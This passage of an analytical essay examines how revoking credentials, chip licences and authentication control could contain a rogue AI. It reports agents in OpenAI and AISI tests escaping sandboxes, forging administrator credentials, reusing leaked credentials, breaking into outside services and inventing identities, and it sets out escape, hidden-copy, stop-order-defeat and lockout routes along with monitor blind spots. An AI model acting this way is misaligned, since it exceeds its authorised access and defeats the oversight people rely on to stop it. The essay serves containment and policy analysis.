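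Even as their share shrank, the old chips would go on working until their owners retired them or they broke. Licences on the new chips could make it hard for a rogue AI to assemble the thousands it would need to train a more powerful successor, but for years it could probably find eight old ones to run on.

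## Cutting off a rogue AI by revoking its access

Disabling a login can stop an AI within minutes, while a chip licence may take a day to run out. In both cases the refusal is only one step, and the people responding have other work to do before and after it. Suppose the employee's AI agent, which looks after her company's cloud servers, starts copying data it has no reason to touch. The company would have to go through seven steps:

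1. Notice the agent's activity among everything else that happens on the servers.
2. Identify the credentials it is using, which may include its own login, the employee's, and any others it has found.
3. Decide to act, and accept that this may lock out the employee and halt whatever depends on the agent.
4. Revoke the credentials at the authentication authority.
5. Wait for every verifier to comply.
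6. Confirm that the activity has stopped, including activity under other names.
7. Prevent a restart by closing the route the agent used and removing any spare accounts or copies.

The second step often conflicts with the need for speed. If administrators revoke the first credential they find, they limit the damage at once, but the agent may switch to another credential and become harder to spot. If they wait until they have found every credential, the agent keeps working. An AI that helps to run the authority could interfere with any of the steps, which is the subject of the next section.

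### Adding up the time

The AI keeps its access for up to:

detection + decision + longest remaining permission + propagation

Detection lasts until people know which credentials the AI is using. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every server that renews tokens. The last two terms add together because a server could issue a new token just before the order reaches it.

Suppose the company takes two hours to detect the problem and half an hour to decide, its tokens last an hour, and the order takes 15 minutes to spread. The agent then keeps its access for up to 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.75 hours. If the servers checked every request with the authority, the token lifetime would no longer add to the delay, and the total would be 2.75 hours.

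The total would be 14.75 hours if the company had to wait for a chip licence with 12 hours left to expire, or 26.75 hours if the chip had just renewed a one-day licence.

An agent keeps some access until its longest-lived token expires, so one with 20 one-hour tokens and a single 30-day token has 30 days of access unless someone finds the 30-day token and blocks it separately.

### Two incidents in July 2026

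In July 2026, two organisations had to stop AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions. Both had turned off some of the usual safeguards to test how well AI models could hack.

The first was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in a supposedly isolated test. Responders linked the activity to the test, and the on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. Staff investigated the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started blocking the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

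On 8 July agents regained access to the internet through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the next day it connected this activity to Hugging Face and began containment.

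The second organisation was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

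| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | 8 July (internet access regained) | 25 July |
| Alert that led to containment | 19 July | 28 July |
| Containment | Began on 20 July | Within about an hour of the alert |
| Time before the alert | 11 days | About 3 days |

In both cases, detection took more than 90% of the time. If AISI had responded instantly, it would have saved one hour out of roughly 73. With OpenAI's 11 days in the formula and the other terms unchanged, the total is almost 266 hours. Replacing the one-hour token with a 12-hour chip licence would add only 4% to that total.

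If detection were fast, the length of a licence would matter a great deal. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face and, about eleven and a half hours later, ran their own commands on its servers. Someone who noticed the extraction immediately, but waited for a 12-hour licence to expire, would have been too late to prevent the agents from running those commands.

The failure after the 27 June alert was different, because the monitoring worked but the people who received the alert did not think it was serious. Agents misbehaving in a hacking test must have looked much like agents doing the test. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that its agents were coordinating with one another.

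### Why OpenAI's revocation did not last

OpenAI attributes the agents' return on 8 July to a separate, previously unknown flaw. The revocation three days earlier therefore failed because OpenAI resumed the tests with agents that had the same kind of task and could find another way out, not because old credentials still worked. Of the seven steps, OpenAI completed the fourth but not the last.

The agents also used credentials that OpenAI could not revoke. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with other agents. Only Hugging Face or the credentials' owners could revoke them.

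Two more discoveries show how hard it can be to revoke every credential. On 9 July agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's internal service that were valid for a year. On 19 July agents running on a different model found a copy of the service's signing key, which earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make a new administrator credential. Deleting accounts one by one does little against an intruder who can make more. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked the test environment's access to the whole service, and later removed the service from that environment. Removing the service that checks credentials makes all credentials for it useless, including forged ones and those valid for a year, but everyone else who needs the service loses it too.

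Confirming the shutdown took even longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they then found another version and shut it down on the 29th.

AISI's incident is less informative about revocation because AISI owned the machines. It ended the runs, isolated the computers and disabled internal access to the most capable models without first having to work out which credentials the agents held. But the agents had left accounts and files on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and later agents in the same test found and reused some of them. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up the accounts and files.

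The agents in both incidents were mainly trying to finish a task, not to survive, and AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of the test machines. An AI that tried to stay hidden would presumably take longer to detect.

### Faster detection

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor other models' written reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the page. OpenAI, which now knows what to look for, estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face and at least nine days before the alert that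 led to containment.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that monitors can have serious blind spots. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a trial in which the monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had been an independent coin toss, there would have been a 96% chance of catching all 40 at least once. Evidently the monitoring could not recognise some kinds of attack at all, so running it more often would not have helped. The trial involved Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's latest model.

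Checking old records can reveal what monitoring missed, but only after the event. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on the congressman's website, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The earliest could have gone undetected for about three months.

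### Kill switches for sale and in Congress

MuleSoft, owned by the business-software firm Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This is useful because an operator who can stop one agent without stopping the rest has less reason to hesitate. MuleSoft says the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but this can be true only of credentials the product controls. Agent Kill Switch could not have cancelled the 14 Hugging Face credentials in July unless Hugging Face had been using it.

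Other mechanisms called kill switches act at different points. OpenAI's procedure stops the computing, Anthropic's monitoring can delay a risky action while it alerts someone, and a chip licence would stop the hardware. Axios writes that "there's no single plug to pull" for a powerful system that runs on many computers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require some of these abilities. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. A company that offers a covered AI system to others would have to be able to stop it from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account, or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would have to check, for instance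 by inspecting the site. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

The bill's checking requirement is a strength, given that OpenAI found another version of its model six days after staff reported the shutdown. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Investigators would need the weights, but somebody could steal them or use them to restart the model.

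The bill might not have covered either of the July incidents. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that OpenAI's incident began inside a test and involved a model it had not released. Lawyers could argue that a test ends once the agents reach somebody else's servers, but it would be better to settle this in the bill than during an emergency. The bill was still in committee as of late November, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

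Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill does name an official, but it is vaguer about when to act, because its definition of a loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Such a case could be a disaster or an ordinary fault, and the official would have to choose a "proportionate" response to either.

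### Borrowed identities and human helpers

When an AI uses a stolen login, revoking that login also locks out its owner, and the AI can switch to another. If the AI has 50 stolen logins and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will miss five on average, and one may be enough for the AI to keep its access.

Identity checks once looked like a better obstacle. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five leading models could copy themselves and keep the copies running. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, covered getting resources, copying the weights out, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none was yet a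 credible threat.

In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time meets it if attempts are independent. It may still be the right measure for a rogue AI, since an AI that can try repeatedly without anyone noticing needs to succeed only once.

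These findings are out of date, because the models in the July 2026 incidents were much more capable. What those models did bears on several parts of the test. OpenAI's agents obtained resources by using other people's credentials and computers, so they didn't need to pass an identity check. They also kept finding ways back to the internet after staff had closed earlier ones. AISI's agent created false identities, although GitHub doesn't normally ask for proof of identity as a bank does. The incidents don't show that a current model could pass a bank's check or maintain an independent copy of itself for months. OpenAI stopped its agents by shutting down the models on its own computers.

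Human helpers are harder to cut off than stolen logins, because their credentials are genuine. A helper could rent computers, sign for deliveries or use a badge to enter a building, and nothing in the authority's records would look wrong. AISI's agent approached real people and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. Those attempts failed, but AISI says some came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant. An AI with money could also pay for help, which is a reason to combine revocation with the payment controls described earlier.

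### Copies on hidden machines

If an AI has copied its weights to a privately owned computer, it no longer needs permission to run. The computer's owner can switch it off, but may be helping it or may not know it is there. Revocation would still limit what the copy could do elsewhere, since it would need credentials to use other people's accounts and machines.

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that authorities would struggle to shut down rogue AIs spread over many hidden clusters of computers. Eight chips in a rented office are harder to find than a large data centre because they draw only about as much power as a few electric ovens, and closing one cluster would not necessarily reveal the others.

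However, hidden clusters need money, chips and replacement parts, and buying the hardware leaves records. An AI that wants to affect the world must also communicate with it, which gives investigators something to trace. Small, scattered clusters are poorly suited to training a more powerful successor, and investigators could have comparable AI systems and far more computers. These are better reasons to think investigators could keep a rogue population small than to think they could find every copy.

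The outcome depends on whether investigators close clusters faster than the AI can add them. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters and investigators close 20% of them each week. If the AI cannot replace any, about 107 are left after ten weeks. If it adds 10% to the surviving clusters each week, about 279 are left, and if it adds 25%, there are still 1,000. Refusing payments and chip licences would slow this growth, even if neither exposed any hidden clusters.

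A copy of an AI is harder to find when it isn't running. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines an AI that stores pieces of itself on many household devices and leaves behind a small program to restart it when people relax their controls, though he admits that the restarted AI might run very slowly. He therefore separates containment, which stops an AI from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people lift the controls after only containing the AI, the danger may return almost in full, and the AI may have learned from its first attempt. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agents could not plan for the restart on 7 July in this way, but the order of events was similar.

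### When revocation is too small a measure

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much disruption they cause. The first two columns of the table below summarise his scheme for an AI that is deliberately resisting control, and the third shows where the access controls discussed so far fit.

| Class | Typical measures | Access controls of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, at most one data centre | Revoking an agent's credentials, suspending its cloud account |
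| 1 | Cutting parts of the network, shutting down groups of data centres | Refusing chip licences across a region |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | None, since the shutdown would disable the verifiers too |

Both July incidents needed only Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher expects few cases to fall just above that level. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond it, so the response may have to go straight from one building to a large part of a country. Even Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on equipment the authorities can control, which an AI running on household devices would not.

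For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, he instead recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. Against an AI that resists, he would keep each measure in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. He also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the systems it protects (a fail-closed design), which means that anyone who can tamper with the breaker can cause a shutdown.

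People may not know which kind of incident they are facing. The research organisation RAND explored this in four crisis exercises, each with a different group of participants. The roughly 50 participants included analysts as well as current and former American officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack disrupts vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents did it and have spread around the world.

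During the first stage, the best response depended on who the attacker was. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war, which would call for military preparations around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks, which they could hardly get while making those preparations. The formula's half-hour for a decision is therefore plausible for one company's agent but very optimistic for a national emergency. If officials waited the full week of the scenario to learn who was responsible, the total would rise from 3.75 hours to more than 171 hours.

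Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Revoking a stolen credential is another such measure, because the company needs to close the account whether the thief is a spy, a criminal or an AI. Officials could start with these measures while they investigated, and leave those that depend on who the attacker is for later.

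Participants doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines selectively. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Many thought an effective response to the AI in the second stage might be nearly impossible. These doubts suggest that experienced officials knew of no plan they could use. They are weak evidence about whether a real shutdown would work, because in RAND's scenario the AI had already spread.

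### Turning off the internet

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme measures that a government might in principle take alone and at short notice. The first is a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area. The second is a global internet shutdown. The third is specialised AI built to fight the rogue AI, for example by hunting it down or competing with it for computing power.

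Discussing Vermeer's work, Gruetzemacher notes that a complete internet shutdown would be especially difficult. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately controlled networks, and no authority can order all of them to disconnect. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading through the rest of the internet. He thinks competing AI would be more useful after a shutdown, for finding surviving copies, because it would not cut off an AI's computers or network as quickly. Nobody has shown that using competing AI this way would work, and an AI with enough freedom to search the world's computers would itself need monitoring.

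An internet shutdown would also interfere with revocation. An authority's orders could not reach disconnected verifiers, so unexpired tokens and downloaded door lists would stay in force. Chips that needed licences would stop one by one, including those used by the people fighting the AI, unless someone delivered new licences by hand. Officials would therefore need to revoke the AI's credentials and wait for the orders to spread before shutting down the internet. They would also need to know how everyone else would manage without the network, which a later section considers.

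## How an AI could gain control of an authentication authority

Revocation works only if the people trying to contain the AI control the authentication authority. An AI might gain control of the authority by stealing the signing key and issuing itself credentials, or by using administrative powers that people had given it for some ordinary purpose. It might also gain control without seizing it, if people came to depend on the AI so heavily that nobody could run the authority without it.

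### What one stolen key can reach

The two best-documented cases of stolen signing power involve human intruders. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the breach at DigiNotar. The intruders entered the company's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and made their first false certificate on 10 July. The report identifies 531 false certificates but cannot rule out others, because the intruders had administrator rights over the servers that held the logs and had altered records there.

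The intruders may never have had a copy of a key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a separate device that signs certificates without revealing the key, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. Some keys were active during the break-in, so the intruders could use the device to sign certificates. The smartcard for the keys DigiNotar used for shop payments reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, so the intruders could not have signed anything with those keys. An AI with access to the right server could likewise use a signing key without copying it.

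DigiNotar's staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after they repaired an automatic test that checked issued certificates against the company's office records. They revoked the ones they knew about and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident. But they had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Attackers used it from 4 to 29 August to intercept traffic from Iran, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which runs an extra check on Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after its staff discovered the breach. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not telling customers or the authorities promptly.

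In 2023, intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US inquiry, found that the key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. With it, the intruders could read almost any mailbox on the service, anywhere in the world. They chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

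The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known break-in. Its staff had written their own alert, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took until 26 June to work out that someone was forging tokens. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained the key, but still did not know nine months later.

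Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. The stolen key therefore still worked more than two years after its planned retirement. A company that fears outages has a reason to delay the routine replacements that make stolen keys useless.

A copied key would give an AI only limited control of an authority. The AI could use it to get in but, as with chip licences, not to keep anyone else out. To lock people out, it would have to forge an administrator's credential, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, and then use that administrator's power to disable accounts. The authority's owners can also stop accepting the key. When Microsoft did so in late June 2023, the intruders almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords, which suggests they had lost their access.

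### AI agents as administrators

An AI could gain control of an authentication authority if people give it the necessary powers, without having to steal them. A company might reasonably let an AI agent reset passwords, disable suspicious accounts or renew expiring credentials. Each task gives the agent some power to admit or refuse people.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that half of the organisations used AI agents for security or monitoring and 41% used them to run infrastructure or IT. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

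Many organisations would also struggle to tell what an agent had done. Agents used shared accounts in 43% of organisations and acted under a person's identity in 31%. Some 68% could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. If an agent at such a company disabled a technician's account, the action might appear in the logs as a colleague's.

The survey also asked how organisations contain an agent. The most common answer, at 49%, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens, which would fail if the agent controlled the authority. Another 42% said they shut down the computing environment it runs in. That could still work, unless staff had to log in through the same authority to do it.

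The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for AI agents and benefits from worrying results. With 228 respondents, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points even if the sample were random. More importantly, the survey had no question about whether an AI administers the authority itself. A security agent might only read logs and raise alarms, with no power to disable an account. The results show that AI agents often work close to login systems and that their access is poorly controlled, but not that they already run many authorities. Their role is probably growing, since 73% of respondents expected agents to become very important or critical to their organisation within a year.

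### Five agents and a stop order

Modest powers can combine into a large one. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, examine a hypothetical military computing system that AI agents help to run. The government lawfully orders the system to stop a high-risk AI program, and the program stops. Sahoo and Shenk ask whether the agents could restart the program while each of them followed its own rules.

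There are five agents:

- A planning agent marks programs as critical to the mission.
- A scheduler can also mark programs as critical, and makes standby copies of them.
- A cyber-defence agent flags suspicious accounts.
- An identity agent cuts off flagged accounts and extends emergency roles.
- A continuity controller restarts critical programs that have stopped.

Four emergency powers, each approved by a different office, make some of these actions possible. The executive issues a roster of who is in command. The cloud operator lets the scheduler decide which programs are critical. The identity team makes emergency roles renewable. The cyber command lets its agent flag accounts without prior approval.

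The system also has two rules that turn out to matter. A stop order becomes void if someone flags the account of the official who gave it, and an order covers only the copies of a program that were on record at the time. With the roster and the power to flag without approval, the agents can undo the stop in four steps:

1. The planning agent, following the roster, marks the stopped program as critical.
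2. The official who ordered the stop is a civilian and is not on the roster, so the cyber-defence agent flags the official's account.
3. The flag makes the order void.
4. The continuity controller finds a critical program that no valid order forbids, and restarts it.

The officials would see nothing wrong, because their records would still list the order as accepted. If they found out some other way, they might be unable to log in and repeat the order because the identity agent had already cut off the flagged account. All this could happen without any agent breaking a rule or aiming for the program to run.

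The scheduler and the continuity controller can also defeat the official's order by acting together. The scheduler marks the program as critical and makes a standby copy, which the order does not cover because the copy did not exist when the order was given. The controller then starts the copy.

Five agents can form 31 groups, counting each agent alone as a group. Eight of the groups contain both the scheduler and the controller. Two more contain the planning agent, the cyber-defence agent and the controller but not the scheduler. Only these 10 groups can defeat the order, so no agent can do so alone.

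The emergency powers follow a similar pattern. No single power is dangerous, but two pairs are: the roster with unapproved flagging, and self-declared priority with renewable roles. There are 16 possible sets of powers, including the empty set. Each dangerous pair appears in four of them, and one set contains both pairs and would otherwise be counted twice, so 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 sets are dangerous. Each dangerous pair involves two offices, so an office that reviewed only its own proposal would find no way to defeat the order.

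These counts assume the system starts with a clean record. If the program were still marked as critical from an earlier emergency and the official's account were still flagged from a routine audit, the continuity controller could restart the program on its own.

Sahoo and Shenk also show that splitting powers among several agents gives no protection by itself, because one agent with all the permissions could do what the five can do together. Splitting helps only if the rules depend on which agent is acting, for example by forbidding an agent to rely on a change it made itself. Even such rules would probably do little if all five agents were copies of the same rogue AI.

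This is a hand analysis of one invented system, without code or experiments. The agents follow fixed rules and cannot learn, plan or resist. The finding that 10 of the 31 groups could defeat a stop order is not an estimate of how often a real one would fail, and the count changes with the rules. If a flag no longer voided an order, 8 groups could still defeat it. If orders instead covered later copies, 6 could, and with both changes none could.

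Parts of the model are more realistic than others. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their cloud programs, does restart stopped programs when its settings require them to be running. But the rule that a flag voids an order is Sahoo and Shenk's own assumption, and they do not claim that any military system has it. They also leave out physical measures such as cutting the power, which might work when every order sent through the computers had failed.

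### Making the stop last

Sahoo and Shenk test several safeguards on the same model. The table gives the main ones.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A protected stop order, which agents cannot alter, flags cannot void and later copies cannot escape | Prevents both ways of restarting the program, if every controller can read the order and recognise the copies | Legitimate programs may have to wait, or may not run at all |
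| Independent monitoring | Officials can see that the program is running again | Extra equipment and more handling of secret data |
| A separate emergency login | Officials can still give orders after the identity agent cuts them off, but only if they know there is a problem | A valuable new target for intruders |
| Withdrawing the controller's power to restart programs | The program stays off, if the withdrawal takes effect no later than the stop | The controller can no longer restore any other program |
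| Allowing only people to mark programs as critical | Prevents a restart, unless the program already has that mark | A human must approve each new urgent defence program |

Monitoring and a separate login are not enough, even together, to keep the program off. Officials could see it running and order it to stop again, but the agents could restart it each time. Keeping it off requires either taking away the agents' power to restart it or making the original order impossible to override.

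The protected order looks like the best of the five, but it is hard to enforce. When a controller loses contact with the record of stop orders, it may restart the forbidden program if it is fail-open. If it is fail-closed, it keeps legitimate programs off too. Sahoo and Shenk give the example of a legitimate program that must restart within two time steps while the record is unavailable for two. Unless the controller has another way to tell the two programs apart, it must either miss the deadline or risk restarting the forbidden program. Chip licences involve a similar trade-off between keeping the hospital's scans running and stopping the rogue AI.

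A stopped program could also evade the order by running as a copy under a new name. To prevent this, the order must cover programs descended from the stopped one, and the system must refuse to run any program whose origin was not recorded. That would also block legitimate programs created while the record-keeping was down. With all these additions, and with limits on extending emergency roles, the agents cannot violate any of the model's requirements. But this assumes that the records of programs' origins are true, and an AI able to falsify them could escape.

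The separate emergency login matters most for an authentication authority. It must not depend on the authority that the agents help to run, or the identity agent could withdraw it along with all other access. A second login page that uses the same account database would not be independent.

### When nobody can run the authority without the AI

An AI could also become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should. Sahoo and Shenk describe an "organizational ratchet", in which agencies hand functions to the AI, shrink their teams and retire the alternatives until leaders can no longer act without it. Staff who approve its recommendations every day may not notice the one they should refuse. Manual procedures stop being usable when nobody practises them.

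Suppose 12 people at a company know how to run the authority by hand. Each year a quarter of those still there leave, and their replacements learn only to supervise the AI. After five years about three of the 12 are left, which is too few to cover nights and holidays. If the managers then begin to distrust the AI, they can still have it switched off. But they may hesitate, because a mistake could lock out all 10,000 employees and there might be nobody who knows how to let them back in. The AI would have gained a great deal of power over the company without refusing any orders.

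Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that nobody has observed the full process they describe, but the DigiNotar case shows how dependence on an authority can delay people who already know it is compromised. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, but the company's government certificates were not all revoked until 28 September. Even in November, when most of DigiNotar's other public certificates were gone, the tax administration still used some with extra precautions. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* treats the episode as a failure in how the government protected its digital communication with citizens, not just as one company's problem.

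The Dutch state could put its own director in charge of DigiNotar because people still ran the company. A company that depended on an AI to run its authority would not have this option, because a new director would have no staff who knew how to carry out instructions.

Deep dependence on an AI would probably take longer to undo than the theft of a key. Engineers can replace a stolen key in days or weeks if verifiers allow it, but training people to run a complicated service can take much longer. But dependence develops slowly and is easy to test for. A company could have its staff try to run the authority for a day without the AI.

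### From refusing logins to taking over

Controlling an authentication authority would let an AI deny people access, but would not give it physical force. It could stop a soldier's badge from opening a door, but it could not make the soldier guard that door. Sahoo and Shenk write, "Political power is not stored in a data centre." They argue that seizing power also requires officials, commanders and operators who comply, and organisations able to use force. They expect both to come from a human political project. That is reasonable as long as people supply the force, but it would be less so for an AI with many robots or weapons of its own.

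A mass lockout would also be noticed quickly. When Google's login service failed in 2020, engineers found the cause within 25 minutes. If millions of people could not work or pay for food, those able to cut the AI's power would have a strong reason to do it. The lockout might also stop the work of power-station staff and repair crews, whom the AI's own machines depend on. It would make sense only if the AI needed no more than a few hours, perhaps to copy itself elsewhere, or if it already had enough force to survive the response.

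A cleverer AI could lock out only the few people able to intervene. Suppose 1% of the company's 10,000 employees have trouble logging in on an ordinary day. That is 100 people, and chance alone would make the number vary by about ten from day to day. If ten engineers knew how to shut the AI down, it could lock out all of them without making the total look unusual. Each would see an error message, call the help desk and wait.

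The Microsoft theft gives this idea some support. The intruders could have opened almost any mailbox but limited themselves to a few hundred accounts, and nobody noticed for a month. But people do not see an error message when someone else reads their email, as they might if they were locked out. The attack on Google's users in Iran continued for more than three weeks before the public warning, even though it reached roughly 300,000 people. Both cases are therefore better evidence that an intruder can secretly use an authority's powers than that one can secretly lock people out.

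Ten locked-out engineers are also more likely than most employees to work out what is happening, particularly if they talk to one another. If each had an independent 20% chance of recognising that the refusal was deliberate, the chance that at least one would recognise it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With three engineers, it falls to 49%. This is a reason to let more people intervene, despite the added risk of impersonation.

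An AI could avoid suspicion by not refusing anyone until the engineers tried to stop it. It would do better to appear to obey even then. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, the officials see the stop order marked as accepted while the program keeps running, so nobody gets an error message or calls the help desk. More engineers would not help much if they all trusted the same false record. Someone would have to check the machines directly, using monitoring that the AI did not control.

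Selective refusal is therefore a more serious danger than a mass lockout, but it mainly gives an AI time. It works only against people who need the authority to act, and a technician who can reach the power supply may not need it. The AI would have to use the delay to gain something more lasting, such as copies on other machines, money or people willing to obey it. If it delayed the engineers for a week and gained none of these, it would then face the same engineers, who would know what it had done.

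## How a small group of people could use the same control

Unlike an AI that captured an authentication authority, the leaders of a government already have soldiers, judges and officials who obey them. With central authentication, those leaders need much less help to exclude people than they would once have needed.

### Fewer people have to agree

Suppose a government wants to shut 6,000 people out of ordinary life. If four officers need half a day to find and arrest each person, the arrests take 12,000 officer-days, so finishing in two days would take 6,000 officers. Refusing service by hand also takes a lot of people. If each person deals with five institutions, such as a bank, an employer and a pharmacy, someone has to send 30,000 instructions, and staff at those institutions have to follow them. If staff ignore 10% of the instructions, 3,000 refusals fail. Everyone who receives an instruction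 also learns what the government is doing.

If all those institutions check one central record, an official can change 6,000 entries with a single command. Bank staff still close the accounts, but nobody asks whether they agree, and they may not know why the record changed. Far fewer people have to consent, although nearly as many may still take part.

A group that controls digital authentication still needs officers to use physical force. If the group withdraws a tenant's electronic key, she can't get back in after she leaves, but officers still have to come and evict her if she is at home. Cutting off people's bank accounts can make the officers' work easier, because those people may leave the country or come to a government office to complain.

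The risk of misuse also depends on how many people can change the record and whether they can do so alone. Suppose five administrators can each change it alone, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing an improper order. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so an official who asks all of them has a 67% chance of finding someone willing. A sixth administrator would raise that to 74%. If the change required all five to act together, the chance that they would all agree would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Real refusals are not independent, since sacking the first person to refuse may frighten the others.

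### Living people in the death records

Americans use their Social Security numbers to prove who they are to employers, banks and benefit offices. The Social Security Administration issues the numbers and keeps a list of deaths, the Death Master File, which helps banks and governments avoid paying people who have died.

On 7 April 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, asked the Social Security Administration to stop suspected terrorists and convicted criminals who were in the country illegally from using their Social Security numbers. Emails that the agency later released (Social Security Administration, 2025) show that its acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, agreed 36 minutes after receiving the request. He wrote that the agency had no suitable way to revoke a number and that the law did not address the matter. He would therefore end these people's "financial lives" by adding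 them to the agency's death file, which he would rename the Ineligible Master File.

The Department of Homeland Security emailed its list the next morning. The email, which the Social Security Administration also released, described immigrants who were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, and whose temporary permission to stay, known as parole, had just ended. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* quotes a White House spokesperson who gave a broader reason, that removing the "monetary incentive" to stay would encourage people to "self-deport".

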